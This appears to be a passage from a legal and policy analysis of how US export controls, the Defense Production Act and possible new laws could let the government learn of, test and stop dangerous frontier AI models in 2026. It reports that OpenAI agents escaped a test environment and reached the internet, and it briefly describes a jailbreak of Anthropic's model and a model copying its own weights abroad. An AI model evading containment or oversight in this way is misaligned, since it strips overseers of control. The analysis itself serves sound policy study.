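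- They do not reach the risk.
- They reach it, but courts would strike down their use.
- Courts would uphold them, but officials can use them arbitrarily.
- Whether anyone uses them depends on who is president.

The July breach is the best evidence that existing powers do not cover the risk. The administration was already controlling who could use GPT-5.6 when a GPT-5.6 model escaped OpenAI's test environment, but controlling customers' access did nothing about what happened inside the company. To refute the claim, someone would have to name a current statute that can make a developer report such an escape or admit an inspector before anyone is hurt. The Defense Production Act is the most promising candidate, because it lets the president collect information from industry and Biden used it to demand safety test results. Opponents of a new law can therefore say that the government's ignorance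 in June was partly its own choice. But the Act is more useful for learning of a danger than for stopping a model that runs only inside its developer's company.

Only a court ruling could settle whether these powers would survive a challenge, and Anthropic did not provide a test case because it obeyed the June order. Other companies may not provide one soon either. Industry representatives told Politico that they hesitated even to press the White House for answers, for fear that it would impose export controls on them. LawAI declined to estimate the odds of a successful challenge because they depend on how an agency uses each power. It thought that safety conditions in federal contracts would probably survive and that the main public arguments against Biden's reporting rule were "legally dubious". It was less sure about a ban on publishing model weights, because in the 1990s courts struck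 down export rules on encryption software as violations of free speech. If an agency lacked clear authorization, Congress could provide it in a new law, but that law would also have to comply with the First Amendment.

There is more evidence of arbitrary use. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a series of interventions at particular companies, made under few published standards. The White House then developed a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish it. The public could not learn which models the framework covered or which "trusted partners" got early access. Under Trump's June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and the tests behind that decision may be classified. Five Democratic senators complained of an "unpredictable approach" and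 warned that it could drive American customers to Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026).

The administration could refute the charge by publishing its criteria and showing that it applies them equally to companies it likes and those it doesn't. Its defenders reasonably argue that some tests must stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model can attack a power grid would help attackers. They can also say that a statute doesn't guarantee fairness, since officials can abuse a vague new law as easily as an old one. But the need to keep test questions secret doesn't explain why the administration won't disclose which companies must take the test, or why they have nowhere to appeal.

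*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) concludes that stability would have to come from Congress, because policy otherwise depends on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". The paper describes an earlier draft of the June order, under which developers could volunteer their models for review before release. The draft explicitly created no licensing requirement. On May 21, the White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, after Sacks telephoned Trump. Trump issued a version of the order on June 2. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced two models offline, which went far beyond anything in the draft.

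Safeguards that survived a change of administration would be good evidence against this claim, but so far the record supports it, since Trump dropped Biden's reporting requirements. Opponents can answer that voters elect a president partly to change policy, and that a statute still needs a president willing to enforce it. Congress can't easily avoid this dependence on the president by creating an independent regulator, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court backed Trump's removal of a Federal Trade Commission member, PYMNTS reported. A statute helps most when it puts a duty directly on companies. A developer required by law to report escapes must do so even under a president who thinks the danger is a hoax, although it may take the duty less seriously if it expects no penalty.

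### A narrow law, licensing, or preparation

Supporters of a narrow law want the government to have more information and a plan for responding. At an event after the breach, Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at LawAI, said, "Voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient" (LawAI, 2026). Arnold asked for mandatory incident reporting with a power to investigate, more visibility into how AI companies use their systems internally, and well-defined ways for the government to respond.

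Opponents reply that light rules become stricter over time. Sacks told Trump in May that even voluntary vetting would act as a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory, according to Politico's account in Fortune (2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favored the vetting, conceded that this could happen. But the objection is stronger against an executive order than against a statute, because a later president can rewrite an order alone, whereas Congress could require reports and forbid an agency to turn them into a permit system unless Congress votes again.

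Licensing would give officials the most control, because a developer could not train or release a frontier model without permission. Amodei's proposal is similar, although he speaks of blocking models that fail a test, not of issuing licenses. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Aviation does, but its regulator can draw on evidence from decades of crashes and on agreed safety tests. Without such tests for AI, a licensing office might approve or delay nearly every model.

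In *Radical Optionality* (2026), LawAI researchers Winter and Bullock oppose both licensing for now and waiting. They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that a government needs years to build the skills to regulate it. They would therefore avoid heavy rules at present and spend almost without limit on preparation, which is the "radical" part of their proposal. They argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing would be worth the money, given what is at stake.

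Most of the proposed program concerns information and staff. Developers would report sensitive findings to a federal agency and publish the rest, and outside auditors would later check their work. Employees could report a serious danger without fear of dismissal, even if their company had broken no law. Congress would give a permanent legal basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers. An agency would also keep the definition of a frontier model up to date. Winter and Bullock point to a vetoed 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

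Winter and Bullock estimate that Biden's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Free-market critics can answer that officials with more staff and information will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this objection seriously and say elected officials must supervise the agencies. They decided not to recommend broader emergency powers because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how a government might use such powers to punish a company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, has argued for relying at least as much on private oversight bodies as on government. Winter and Bullock think he is probably right, but his plan still needs a capable public office to supervise those bodies.

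People who most fear loss of control have the opposite complaint. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that the classic loss-of-control scenarios call for "quick and decisive executive action above all else", but most of their measures would help the government learn of a danger and test for it, and few would help stop one. They do suggest rules that take effect only after a specified trigger, and Congress could include a shutdown power among them. They wrote in April, before the summer's escapes, and accepted that preparation would no longer be enough once transformative AI was imminent and serious dangers were appearing. Whether the July breach met that condition is now one of the main disagreements among supporters of a new law.

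## Whether export controls can stop a dangerous model

The June 2026 order against Anthropic, the only known case of its kind, was a response to fears of misuse. Officials believed a hacker could get past one model's safeguards and use it to break into other people's computers. No AI system had escaped human control, but the case is still relevant because an official who can shut down a model over fears of misuse might also be able to shut down one that escapes.

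### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They were versions of the same model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and only a limited set of customers could use it.

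On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in a Bloomberg story carried as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Under the export rules, a foreign person is a company organized abroad or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement therefore applied to an engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's offices as well as to a customer in Moscow. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say what the danger was.

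Officials call this an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, uses such letters to impose a license requirement on one company immediately, without a public rulemaking. BIS had sent them fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to restrict sales to particular customers in China, and often followed them with a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concluded that the tool was familiar but the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

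Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night and left its other models running. The two sides then gave very different accounts of why the letter was sent. David Sacks said a "trusted partner" had found the jailbreak. That partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher's finding reached officials through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

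Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had given the company only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request. Anthropic admitted that somebody would probably find one eventually. Its strategy was to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to watch for them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

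Part of this disagreement is about how to judge an ability that both defenders and attackers use. When a model finds flaws in code for a programmer to repair, an intruder can exploit the same flaws. But if Fable was no better at finding them than its competitors, as Anthropic said, removing only Fable would have protected nobody. The government published no evidence that Fable was better.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, which has more safeguards, stayed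 blocked. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the worry was who might use the model, since the approved organizations included operators of critical infrastructure.

He withdrew the whole requirement on June 30, ending 18 days of restrictions, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). According to the June 26 letter, Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", but it was unclear how the company had dealt with the original jailbreak.

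### The statute on emerging technologies

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, sets out a sequence:

1. The president sets up a continuing process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
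2. Those agencies draw on public and classified information. They weigh what other countries are developing and what controls would do to American development, and they allow a period for public notice and comment.
3. The commerce secretary then controls exports of the technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", meaning through that process. The secretary may publish regulations or impose interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".
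4. In setting the level of control, the secretary considers which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology for what.

The third step helps the government, because Congress explicitly allowed control by letter. But Congress allowed such letters for technology that the agencies had already identified. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether rival models had the same abilities and who would decide when to restore access.

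Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, gave a partial answer at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. State, Defense and Energy review export license applications, he said, but for "is informed" letters "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process". Asked about Jassy, he replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments.

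Kessler was describing how BIS handles licenses and letters. The section 4817 process comes earlier and determines which technologies the secretary may control under that section. If the agencies had already identified frontier AI models, the June letter could rest on that finding, but Kessler did not cite such a finding in S&P Global's account. The government could argue that interim controls would be useless in an emergency if it first had to wait for public comments. A judge might sympathize, but that reading would leave very little meaning in the requirement that the technology be "identified".

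### The rule on military intelligence

The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS writes under the 2018 act. It avoids the problem of identification because it applies to any item those regulations cover. But it is limited by its purpose, since BIS may send a letter under it only when there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military intelligence in certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus countries in two other groups that the regulations treat as especially restricted. It is aimed at organizations such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

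The forbidden use is also defined narrowly, as developing, producing, operating, maintaining or repairing weapons and certain other military items in support of such an organization. Lutnick's letter did not explain how either model would contribute to that.

The government's best argument that a rule about nine or ten governments can justify a license requirement for every foreigner relies on the word "diversion". A Russian officer can open an account through a front company in Dubai or pretend to be in Toronto, so a ban limited to Russian addresses would be easy to evade. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that, given the models' reported abilities, the finding of an unacceptable risk has some factual basis. But it describes a license requirement on these grounds, regardless of country or use, as "without precedent".

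The regulation also allows BIS to require a license for "specific exports", and an order covering every transaction with every foreigner is hard to describe as specific. The June 26 exemption further weakens the case for the order, because it showed that Commerce could sort approved organizations from others within two weeks. The government can reply that it needed those two weeks and that a broad order was the safe choice in the meantime. That is a reasonable defense of a short emergency measure, but it would be a poor defense of an indefinite order, especially because BIS must presume under the regulation that it will deny any license application.

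Mayer Brown points out that Commerce could instead have published a control in a holding category for items its main list does not yet cover. Every developer could then have read which technical abilities worried the government. That would have answered much of Rozenshtein's complaint about missing standards, and Congress would not have had to pass a new statute. But it would not have settled whether the government can treat the use of a model as an export.

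### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

When a customer in Canada uses Fable, they send text and get text back, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. To require a license for this, the government has to say what has been exported. Rozenshtein identified three possible answers, which differ in whom they affect and how well the law supports them.

| What Commerce would control | Who would lose access | Legal support |
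|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Fairly strong, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Particular dangerous outputs | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable, if Commerce names the controlled item that the output helps someone make or use |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Weak, because BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service |

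In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and added the weights of some advanced models to the list of controlled technologies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation", and stopped enforcing it. Even in force, the rule would not have supported the June order, because its controls on models covered only unpublished weights, and Fable's customers never received any weights.

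BIS's past advice on cloud computing, where a customer uses a provider's machines over the internet, is the main obstacle to the broadest reading. In an opinion to a company, Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) wrote that selling computing capacity falls outside the regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". The provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) explains that under a second opinion, from 2011, a provider made no export to its own foreign staff who might see customers' controlled data, because it was not the exporter of that data. The third, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), found no export of software when foreigners use it in the cloud without downloading it.

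All three opinions remain on the bureau's website, and companies have relied on them for years. They do not fit an AI model perfectly. The 2009 opinion was about renting out machines on which customers ran programs, and the 2011 opinion was about data that belonged to somebody else. Anthropic runs its own model, which produces new information in response to each request. BIS also warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to a different answer. An agency can change its position, but it would normally be expected to explain why, and Lutnick did not mention the change in his letter.

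#### Foreigners inside the United States

Under the export regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country, even if nothing leaves the US. A company could therefore need a license for India to show a controlled model's weights to an engineer from India in a San Francisco office.

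*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, argues that answering a prompt is not a "release". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access, because the technology has to be revealed. Fable's users never saw its weights, design or source code.

The essay also compares AI models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The deemed export rule covers source code but explicitly excludes object code, even though a skilled person can laboriously recover source code from object code. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of learning a model's secrets by questioning it should not make access to the model a release either.

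Commerce could respond by citing distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this to its models, so the danger isn't purely theoretical, and the analogy with object code may understate it. But distillation produces a new model with some of the original's abilities, and the original weights stay secret. Because it takes so many questions, it would also justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on a single question from a foreign student.

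#### Outputs as technology

Rozenshtein's alternative argument does not depend on the word "release". The regulations define technology to include information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, and some software for carrying out cyberattacks is controlled. If a model tells a foreign user how to build such software, the answer itself may be controlled technology, and Anthropic has plainly sent it to the user. BIS allowed for this possibility in its 2014 opinion, writing that although no software had been exported, "there may be export of technology".

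The theory is promising for a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. His letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help someone make. The Harvard Law Review essay also objects that answers nobody has yet requested are at most potential access. Rozenshtein acknowledged that Commerce could justify banning all foreign use over some dangerous answers only if it showed that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them, and the two sides disputed whether the safeguards could.

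### What Congress thought the law covered

On January 12, 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of controlled technology over a network if the secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The June letter seemed to be written as if the department already had this power.

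The bill's supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies that rent time on advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," Representative Bill Huizenga said in the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that as the law stood, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that current laws do not "explicitly" cover remote access.

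Mayer Brown infers that Commerce lacked the power, because Congress would hardly need to add remote access if it already counted as an export. This is fair evidence of how legislators and the industry understood the law, and a challenger could combine it with the major questions doctrine, under which unenacted bills can count against an agency. But one chamber's vote doesn't change a statute. Legislators also sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has, and Amo's wording is consistent with that purpose.

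The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and has not moved since, according to the legislative tracker The Lobby (*Remote Access Security Act*). A companion bill from Senator David McCormick has been in the same committee since December 2025. Both will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in January 2027.

Passing the act would give an order like the one in June a much stronger legal basis, but the order would still cover only foreigners. American customers and the developer's American staff could keep using the model.

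### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American litigation technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked the federal district court in Washington to throw out the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and a separate law on economic emergencies, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

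Legion also argued that the model or its outputs were "informational materials", such as books and films, whose export Congress has protected from sanctions. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the export regulations as lacking this protection. But section 4817 refers to the same protection and forbids the secretary to control such materials under its emerging-technology power, so the argument may be stronger against the part of the order that relied on that power than the essay suggests. It would not necessarily defeat the part that relied on military intelligence.

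Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and there is no reported ruling in the case on whether the order was lawful. A court will usually dismiss a challenge to a withdrawn order unless the government is likely to do the same thing again. To argue that it is, Legion could cite Kessler's testimony to the House committee. According to S&P Global, he said BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting models if their developers ignored the voluntary process that the president set up in June.

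A future challenger would also start at a disadvantage. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of what Commerce does under it from the Administrative Procedure Act (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). This removes the usual duty to consult the public and the usual right to court review, although the comment period in section 4817 survives because it comes from the export act itself. The exemption also complicates the use of *Loper Bright*, which rested on the Administrative Procedure Act.

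A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution or goes entirely beyond what a statute allows. The second kind of claim is hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in football that rarely succeeds. Orders based on weak legal reasoning may therefore last longer in export control than elsewhere, which helps officials respond to a real emergency but also makes it easier for them to retaliate against a company.

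Some suspected that the June order was a punishment, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk. Judges have disagreed about that separate dispute. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that in September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in another of Anthropic's cases. Neither decision settles what Commerce may do under the export laws, but together they make it hard to predict how a court would treat a claim that an export order was meant as punishment.

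### The same power against the Hugging Face breach

Suppose an official had learned in late June that OpenAI's agents were getting out of their test environment, and had tried to stop them with an "is informed" letter. The official would have needed an export, but OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, the prototype that did most of the damage was running on OpenAI's own systems, and no foreign customer was using it. Section 744.22(b) would also have been a poor fit, because nothing suggested that a foreign military intelligence service would get the prototype.

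The only obvious way to apply export controls would have been through OpenAI's foreign employees. Commerce could have required a license before they worked with the prototype's weights, which is the use of deemed exports with the best legal support. But the test could have continued with American staff. Rozenshtein warned, in discussing Anthropic, that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

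The June order never prohibited Americans from using Fable or Mythos. Both models became unavailable to everyone only because Anthropic couldn't sort its hundreds of millions of users by nationality. A developer knows or can find out the nationality of its own employees, so it could obey a similar order and keep running the model inside the company.

Export law probably would not stop an AI system from copying its own weights to a server abroad, even though sending a model out of the country is an export in the ordinary sense and Commerce could have required a license for it in advance. A license requirement works by making people afraid of the penalty, and a system that has escaped its developer's control will not apply for a license. The threat of a penalty could still push the developer to guard its weights better, provided that the developer could be punished for an export it did not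 intend. But by the time Commerce learned of the copy, the weights would already be abroad, and an order could not prevent the export.

Of the four tasks, export controls serve mainly to stop a model, and they work best when the developer is offering it to the public. They create no general duty to report an escape. BIS can learn something from a license application, but a developer that exports nothing has no reason to file one. Export controls also do not entitle anyone to test a model. CAISI could assess Anthropic's models because it works with developers by agreement. On responsibility, the 2018 act provides for fines and up to 20 years in prison for people who willfully break export rules, but those penalties punish the unlicensed export. Hugging Face could not have used them to recover the cost of cleaning up its servers.

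The power is also useful as a threat. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, since the president's June 2 executive order had set up only a voluntary framework for sharing models before release. Kessler replied with the remark about "tools at our disposal". Fear of another letter may well persuade developers to show officials a model early, which would help the government learn about the model and test it, though the export laws require neither. That fear gives the government less influence over a model like OpenAI's prototype, which the company never planned to release.

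## Whether defense production and emergency powers reach AI developers

Export controls would have done little about the tests inside OpenAI in July, because nothing needed to leave the country. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law on directing industry for national defense, can apply to activity within the country. President Biden used it to require AI developers to report on their training runs and safety tests.

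### The Act expires on December 11

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has not always done so on time. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

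A stopgap spending law then moved the Act's expiration date again, to December 11, 2026, in a single sentence (Congressional Record, 2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* gives the votes as 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, and the law took effect in early September. The sentence changed only the date, so in early December the Act is still in force with the same powers. The administration is using it, and in October announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

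If Congress does not extend the Defense Production Act again, the president will lose the power to demand information from companies and to place compulsory orders. A few provisions are permanent, including those on voluntary agreements among companies and protection from liability. *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that companies would still have to carry out contracts they had already made under the Act. A continuing duty to report safety tests could end with the Act, because it is not a contract.

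A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) found no companion bill in the Senate as of August. The House bill would allow compulsory orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That limit might not restrain a president much, since the president declares national emergencies.

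### What each part lets the president do

The Act originally had seven parts, called titles, of which three remain. Congress let the other four expire in 1953, including Title II, which allowed the government to take private property.

| Part of the Act | What the president can do | Task it could serve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title I: priorities | Put a defense order ahead of a company's other orders | Test, if the government buys access for its testers | Best suited to products the company already sells |
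| Title I: compelled contracts and allocation | Make a company accept a contract; distribute materials, services and facilities | Test and stop, on a broad reading | Presidents have rarely used allocation since the Korean War |
| Title III: incentives | Offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments | Test, by paying for secure facilities | A company can refuse the money |
| Title VII: information | Demand reports and records; inspect premises | Learn, and perhaps test | The demand must serve the purposes of the Act |
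| Title VII: voluntary agreements | Let competitors cooperate with a defense against antitrust suits | Stop, if developers agree to | No company has to join |

The Pentagon already wants to use voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act. A senior official said in June that they would let companies "essentially collude" on supply problems (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

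None of the three titles does much to hold a developer responsible for harm. The Act's own penalty is for willfully disobeying an order, and it is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Section 707 protects companies by providing that nobody is liable for damages "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order. If the Pentagon compelled a developer to run a model and the model broke into a hospital's network, the developer could argue that the harm resulted from obeying the government, and the hospital might recover nothing.

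### The reporting rule of 2023

Biden's October 2023 order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a powerful general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. One of its examples was a model that permitted "the evasion of human control or oversight", so the reporting requirement explicitly covered loss of control as well as misuse.

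Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to report:

- their training of such models, and how they kept it secure
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
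- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously.

The order did not name the section of the Act it relied on. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* traces the reporting duty to section 705, in Title VII, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Commerce had mostly used that section to survey industries that matter to defense, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, described the new duty as another survey, in which companies would tell the department "every time they train a new large language model". Commerce said in January 2024 that it had begun requiring reports, but six months later it had published almost no details. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when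 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The rule might not have warned anyone about the July breach. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission in May, during the kind of testing that the reports covered. But the order did not specifically require companies to report an escape, and a quarterly report covering May might not have arrived before the attack began on July 8. Section 705 is worded broadly enough for a president to demand faster reports of escapes and near misses, at least while the Act remains in force. This is probably the most useful existing power for learning of a danger.

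#### Whether the rule was lawful

No court ruled on the 2023 duty before Trump revoked it. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) made the most detailed case that it was unlawful. Section 705 covers information needed for "the enforcement or administration of this Act" and for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Mehra, then a law student at Yale, argued that this ties every demand to the Act's purpose of keeping essential goods available. AI was not in short supply, and Biden's order focused on matters such as fraud, discrimination and lost jobs.

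Mehra thought a future order could survive if it had a concrete connection to national defense, cited a specific threat, and tied its measures to tangible defense needs. A president writing such an order now could cite the July breach as the threat, which Biden couldn't do in 2023.

The connection to national defense is also easier to find than Mehra suggests. The Act defines "national defense" to include protecting critical infrastructure, which can be "physical or cyber-based". It also includes emergency preparedness, and the disaster law it refers to covers emergencies from an "accidental or man-caused event". An AI agent that escapes from a test and shuts down a power company fits those words reasonably well. Mehra reads the phrase as referring to things like industrial accidents, but that reading does not obviously exclude an accident at an AI developer. The reporting duty in Biden's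 order also covered only models that could pose serious risks. The order's passages about discrimination mostly concerned its other parts, so they are weak evidence against the duty.

Mehra's argument is stronger on deference. Courts usually defer more to the president in foreign affairs, and Mehra expected them to uphold a demand that companies disclose weaknesses a foreign adversary could exploit. An American system that escapes from an American company does not involve a foreign adversary, so courts would probably defer less to a president concerned about loss of control.

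### The Pentagon's threat of February 2026

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the new terms by that Friday.

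Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concluded that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which is much more coercive than a demand for reports. The law clearly allows the Pentagon to require that its requests to Claude be answered before those of other customers, and the government regularly uses such priority orders, including for software. But Hegseth wanted different terms, and might have wanted a different model.

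Each side had a reasonable argument about the contractual limits. The government could say that Claude without them was the same product, with the same weights. The Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, which could include requiring the seller to drop its restrictions. Anthropic could answer that it had never offered an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government was demanding a new product. Commerce's regulations normally let a company refuse a priority order for something it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language arguably favored the government.

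Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe the government can use the Act to make a company produce something it does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, had replied that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could also claim that the First Amendment protects its decisions about how a model should behave, a question the courts haven't settled.

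Rozenshtein compared forcing a developer to retrain a model to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a judge in New York refused to order Apple to help because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, however, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly lets the president compel companies to do some things.

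An official who feared losing control of a model would want more safeguards, whereas Hegseth wanted fewer, but the legal problem would be much the same. If the president can attach conditions to an allocation of Claude, he could require Anthropic to keep the model off the internet during tests. If the government can't compel a developer to retrain a model to remove its safeguards, it probably can't use the same statutory language to compel retraining that adds them.

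The Pentagon eventually blacklisted Anthropic under a different power, so the threat led to no ruling on Title I. Baker had observed that a potential power is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result" without anyone invoking it. A threat can quickly sway a company that sells to the government, but it leaves everyone else unsure what the law allows.

### Doubts about compulsory vetting

In May 2026 the administration was considering whether to require developers to give the government access to new models before release. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) concluded that the Defense Production Act probably couldn't support this, and proposed voluntary testing instead. They found that handing over a model for testing "does not fit neatly" into Title I, III or VII of the Act. Title I covers contracts for defense needs, and an ordinary commercial model may have little direct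 connection to any particular defense effort. Title III provides funding. Title VII is a "potpourri" of provisions that mostly help officials administer the rest of the Act, and officials have used its power to collect information to look for weak points in supply chains.

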